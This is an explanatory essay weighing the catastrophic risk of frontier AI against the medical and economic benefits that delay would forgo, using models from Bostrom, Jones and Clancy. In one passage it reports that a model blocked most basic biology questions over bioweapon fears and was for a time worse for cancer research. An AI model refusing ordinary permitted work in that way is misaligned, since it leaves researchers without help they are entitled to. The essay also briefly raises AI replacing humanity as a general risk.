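In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who already exist. He says other considerations would matter to an overall judgement. In the paper's online discussion, someone who appears to be Bostrom writes that he wouldn't endorse this narrow view all things considered.

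### A break-even rule

The trade-off reduces to a simple rule. A year's delay is worth it if

cut in catastrophic risk > benefit forgone / what is at stake

Suppose frontier AI would lead to cures that give another 20 years of life each to 30 million people a year, about half of the 62 million who die annually. A year's delay would mean losing 600 million years of life. A catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people now alive would take 40 years of life from each of them, or 320 billion years. Delay would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about 0.19 percentage points (600 million divided by 320 billion), for example from 5% to 4.8%.

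Whether a year of safety work could achieve that depends on the initial risk. Researchers would have to remove about a fiftieth of a 10% risk, or nearly a fifth of a 1% risk. If the risk is below 0.19%, a year's delay would not be worthwhile even if it made AI perfectly safe.

In October 2023 Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at between 10% and 25%. For anyone who shares that estimate, the threshold for justifying delay is low. But such a catastrophe might not kill everyone. If it killed one person in ten, the threshold would be ten times higher, at 1.9 points.

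Other assumptions lower the threshold. If frontier AI has only a 50% chance of producing these cures, the threshold halves from 0.19 to about 0.09 points. A catastrophe would also destroy the cures. If they would eventually have added ten years to the average life, each person stands to lose 50 years instead of 40, and the threshold falls from 0.19 to 0.15 points.

Bostrom's formulas imply a much higher threshold of around two percentage points a year. In his simplest model, it pays to keep waiting as long as

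yearly fall in risk > m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

where P is the current risk of catastrophe, m₀ is the share of people who die each year before superintelligence, and m₁ is the share who die each year after it. The length of the lives that people stand to gain almost cancels out, because both the people who die waiting and the people who die in a catastrophe lose the same 1,400 years. The threshold is therefore slightly less than the share of people who die each year.

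Bostrom sets that share at 2.5%, because a constant 2.5% annual chance of dying gives an average of 40 remaining years. But 2.5% of 8 billion people is 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Death rates are low for the young and rise with age, and the current world average is about 0.8%. At an initial risk of 20%, using 0.8% instead of 2.5% cuts the threshold from 1.9 points to about 0.55.

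This makes a large difference to Bostrom's advice. For a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from eight months to about 11 years. With a death rate of 1%, which allows for people now alive growing older, it would be nearly nine years. So even with 1,400-year lives at stake, the simplest model supports a fairly long delay where Bostrom recommends almost none. Versions of his model in which life after superintelligence is better as well as longer favour launching sooner.

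### Comparing racing with a slower pace

If developers slowed down, scientists would still have existing AI, and governments could still carry out reforms. The benefit lost by delaying is therefore only what frontier AI would add to existing AI and to any reforms made in the meantime. People who say that delay would lead to deaths usually compare a world with frontier AI to a world without AI instead.

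Suppose that, in the illustration, reform and existing AI would supply a quarter of the cures anyway. A year's delay would then forgo 450 million years of life instead of 600 million, and the threshold would fall from 0.19 points to 0.14. This helps the case for delay slightly, but it changes the conclusion only for people who think a year of safety work cuts the risk by between 0.14 and 0.19 points. It would not sway someone who favours delay because they put the reduction at a whole point, or someone who opposes it because they put the reduction at a hundredth of a point.

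A quarter may be too low, since reform and existing AI delivered about two-thirds of the available gain in speed in the earlier example of a single drug. If they delivered the same share of the gain in the number of cures, the threshold would fall to 0.06. But frontier AI might find many more drugs that work, which a comparison of speeds leaves out.

Reform may also make frontier AI more useful, which is the bigger complication. The figure of 0.14 is based on the assumption that reform adds nothing to what frontier AI would eventually achieve. If faster trials let more of its discoveries reach patients, a year without it means a greater loss. The table shows four invented cases.

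| Effect of reform | People helped a year, reform and existing AI | People helped a year, with frontier AI too | Forgone by a year's delay | Threshold (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 0 | 30 million | 30 million | 0.19 |
| Replaces some of AI's gain | 7.5 million | 30 million | 22.5 million | 0.14 |
| Adds as much with AI as alone | 7.5 million | 37.5 million | 30 million | 0.19 |
| Adds much more with AI | 7.5 million | 50 million | 42.5 million | 0.27 |

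Reform reduces the losses from delaying frontier AI only if the two are substitutes, meaning that reform does more good without frontier AI than with it. In medicine they look more like complements, since reform saved 3.25 years per drug without AI and four years with it. Someone who campaigns for faster clinical trials to weaken the case for racing could therefore end up strengthening it.

However, the same reasoning weakens the case for racing before the reforms are in place. If today's trial system would let AI's cures reach only 10 million people a year, the threshold is 0.06 points. Delay loses the least benefit while institutions can't yet use what frontier AI would discover, and at the pace institutions usually change, that could be the case for much of the next decade. A government that wanted both safety and cures could slow AI first and use the time to reform its trial system.

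Bostrom also argues that if people expected a medical breakthrough to cut ageing-related deaths by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with fewer deaths than in ten years of waiting under present conditions. Such a breakthrough could come from existing AI or from ordinary medical research. He doesn't estimate how likely it is, but says it is more plausible if superintelligence is decades away. He doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would cut deaths quickly, because new treatments need long trials. None of the reforms considered so far would cut deaths by anything close to 90%, so this argument for waiting depends on a medical discovery, not just better institutions.

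### How much risk is growth worth?

Longer lives aren't the only benefit that AI developers promise. Charles Jones has also asked how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. In the first of two models, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, and that each year of using it carries a small chance of killing everyone. It is worth continuing until

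value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly risk

Americans today value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. If the yearly risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 10, so people should use the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. If the risk is 2%, the right-hand side is 5, which is below six, so they should shut the AI down at once. Jones made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is to the risk.

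How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. People should then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. People should then stop using the AI after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction.

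Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% and half the deaths | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
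| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Unless γ is close to 1, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. Halving the death rate justifies a much larger one, because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra dollar does. The case for accepting a large risk therefore rests mostly on medicine, which is also where metascience reforms have the most to offer.

Jones's formula can show how much reform would change the acceptable risk from frontier AI. Suppose γ is 2 and frontier AI would halve the death rate. If reform and existing AI achieved a quarter of that reduction without frontier AI, the acceptable risk would fall from 29% to 24%. If they achieved half, it would fall to 18%, and if they achieved all of it, to about 4%. Reform and existing AI would therefore have to replace most of frontier AI's medical benefit to lower the acceptable risk greatly.

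As with Bostrom's 97%, these limits compare using AI with never using it. A person who would accept a 29% risk to have AI at all should still wait a year if that would reduce the risk to 20%. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety is improving. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended the model to include pauses and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, found that some pauses were worthwhile. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the risk of launching AI against the other dangers civilisation faces while waiting. Binder was surprised by how easily taking a risk of a few per cent could be rational.

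Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, and Jones accepts that their view would justify more caution.

It might also be possible to buy safety with money instead of time. Jones derives the value of a year of life from a value of about $10 million for the whole life of a 40-year-old. On that basis, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.19 percentage points is worth about $19,000 per American. Jones (2025), in the slides for *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists a follow-up paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk. If extra spending could make AI as safe as extra years would, the case for delay would be weaker. But some safety work has to wait for results, much as clinical trials do.

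### Counting people not yet born

The thresholds so far leave out future generations. Including them makes a catastrophe far worse, while a year's delay harms them much less, since most of the cures would still arrive before they were born. The table repeats the original illustration for longer futures, assuming the population stays at 8 billion.

| What a catastrophe would destroy | Years of life | Threshold (points) | If reform and existing AI supply a quarter of the cures |
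|---|---|---|---|
| The remaining lives of people now alive | 320 billion | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| The next 100 years | 800 billion | 0.075 | 0.056 |
| The next 1,000 years | 8 trillion | 0.0075 | 0.0056 |

If the next thousand years count in full, a delay that cuts the risk by one part in 10,000 is worth more than a year of cures. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations. Reform then hardly matters to the decision, because the benefit lost to delay is tiny by comparison, with or without reform.

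One objection is that AI might replace humanity without ending civilisation. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* points out that intelligence originating on Earth could still spread through the universe. Replacement would be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive but not an astronomical loss, so the threshold would go back to the one for existing people.

This objection holds only if the AI systems would have lives as valuable as those of human descendants. If there is a 50% chance that they would, the threshold for a thousand-year future roughly doubles, to 0.014 points, which is still far below 0.19. It also doesn't apply to a catastrophe that leaves no capable AI behind, such as an engineered plague.

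Jones found that giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk to over 90%, because every later generation also lives longer. This second result seems to contradict the argument above. The contradiction disappears when the alternative is a delay, because future generations lose a great deal if frontier AI never arrives but very little if it arrives a few years late.

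### When faster science is itself dangerous

Reform has risks too. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, gives the example of a philanthropist who pays for better scientific institutions. Science speeds up and people become healthier and richer, but somebody also discovers sooner how to engineer a deadly virus. If defences against the virus depend on AI, and the reforms don't make that AI arrive any sooner, the philanthropist has lengthened the period of danger.

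Clancy first estimated the value of science without this danger. On his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He then calculated that, if the new dangers can't end civilisation, they would have to kill about 0.15% of the world's population, or 12 million people, every year to cancel out this benefit.

He took forecasts of the danger from a tournament in which 170 people debated long-term risks and revised their estimates. Half were specialists, and half were "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within some five-year period by 2100, and the median specialist gave about 10%. Both groups' forecasts imply yearly deaths well below 0.15%, so on this measure faster science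 is still worth having.

The answer is less clear if the new dangers could end civilisation. Clancy calculates that the specialists' estimate of the yearly risk of extinction is 140 times the superforecasters'. On the specialists' figures, faster science does more harm than good if the future is worth more than about 100 years of present-day wellbeing, a threshold that is vastly higher on the superforecasters' figures. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, though nobody has much of a record of predicting events this rare.

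So reformers can't claim that their route is free of catastrophic risk. But that risk is a poor argument for racing, because frontier AI would also bring dangerous biology forward, probably by more, and might guide people without specialist training through the work. On the earlier estimate, reforms to funding and research practice, adopted at a realistic pace, would add only a few months of progress over a decade, so they would bring dangerous discoveries forward by about that much.

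Clancy's concern also applies more to some reforms than to others. A better way of choosing biology grants speeds up discovery across the field, including harmful discoveries. Faster approval of clinical trials applies to treatments that scientists have already invented, so it helps patients without adding to knowledge of how to design a virus. Trial rules therefore look like the best reform to start with, for safety as well as speed.

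### Who would wait

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, hopes for delays in AI development, even though she has more reason than most people to want faster cures. She carries a mutation that gives her a high risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and one in four carriers get breast cancer by age 40. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026, she writes that surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier, when she was 35. Amodei was once her mentor, and both had hoped to use AI to detect cancer.

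One of her reasons is that she doesn't expect more powerful AI to cure cancer soon, because cancer data are scarce and researchers can't experiment freely on patients. She calls the intelligence of existing AI "formidable and underused". Her doctoral students already describe an analysis in plain English and leave the programming to AI. She is sure AI will contribute to a cure, and would welcome more powerful systems if that were all they did. But she thinks developers are moving too fast for society to make sure their other effects are good.

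She also describes how the risk of misuse can make a model less useful. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, it blocked most basic questions about biology because it feared that people would use the model to make bioweapons. For a time, this made the new model worse for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. If stronger models need stronger restrictions on biology, some of their medical benefit will have to wait for safety research, however fast developers build them.

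Pierson's choice carries weight because she would bear some of the harm herself, but other patients might reasonably choose differently. A woman at high risk of cancer in ten years can wait for a safer system, but a man who will die next year can't. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer earlier dates than people who are young and comfortable. A society that gave extra weight to its worst-off members would then move faster than one that counted everyone equally. Jones similarly expects poorer people to accept more risk, since extra income does more for them.

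These are claims about people's interests, and people don't always want what a model implies they should. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom criticises Bostrom's paper and a recent one by Amodei for supporting faster AI development, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, which should make him keener on early cures than the average person, but he worries more about whether AI will kill him before he turns 65.

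### Motives that reform leaves in place

Even if reforms such as halving the length of clinical trials succeeded completely, they would remove only one reason for racing. Companies also want revenue, and each fears that customers and investors will go to a rival with a better model. Governments want military and economic power, and fear that another country will get it first. Some researchers want to build something extraordinary.

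Rivalry also supports an argument for racing that doesn't depend on scientific gains. A developer may believe that someone will build superintelligence soon regardless of what the developer does, and that the world is safer if a careful company gets there first. On this view, a careful company that slows down raises the risk. Better grants and trials don't address this argument. Rebutting it would require showing that the supposedly careful company is no more careful than its rivals, or that its rivals would slow down too.

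The cut in risk in the break-even rule therefore has to be net of any risk the delay adds, so it could be negative. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less scrupulous companies or secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance suddenly once the pause ended. A pause that came too early might discredit later ones, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

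He thinks the least dangerous kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on safety work, because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But the leaders are now only a few months apart, so such a pause would be short, and a longer one would require rivals to agree. He suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

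Some of the pressure for restraint comes from inside AI companies. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation drew attention to warnings from staff at OpenAI and Anthropic about the risks of AI. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) described growing alarm in the industry and a struggle to turn the warnings into action. Warnings alone don't change the incentive to race, because a worried company still faces the same rivals.
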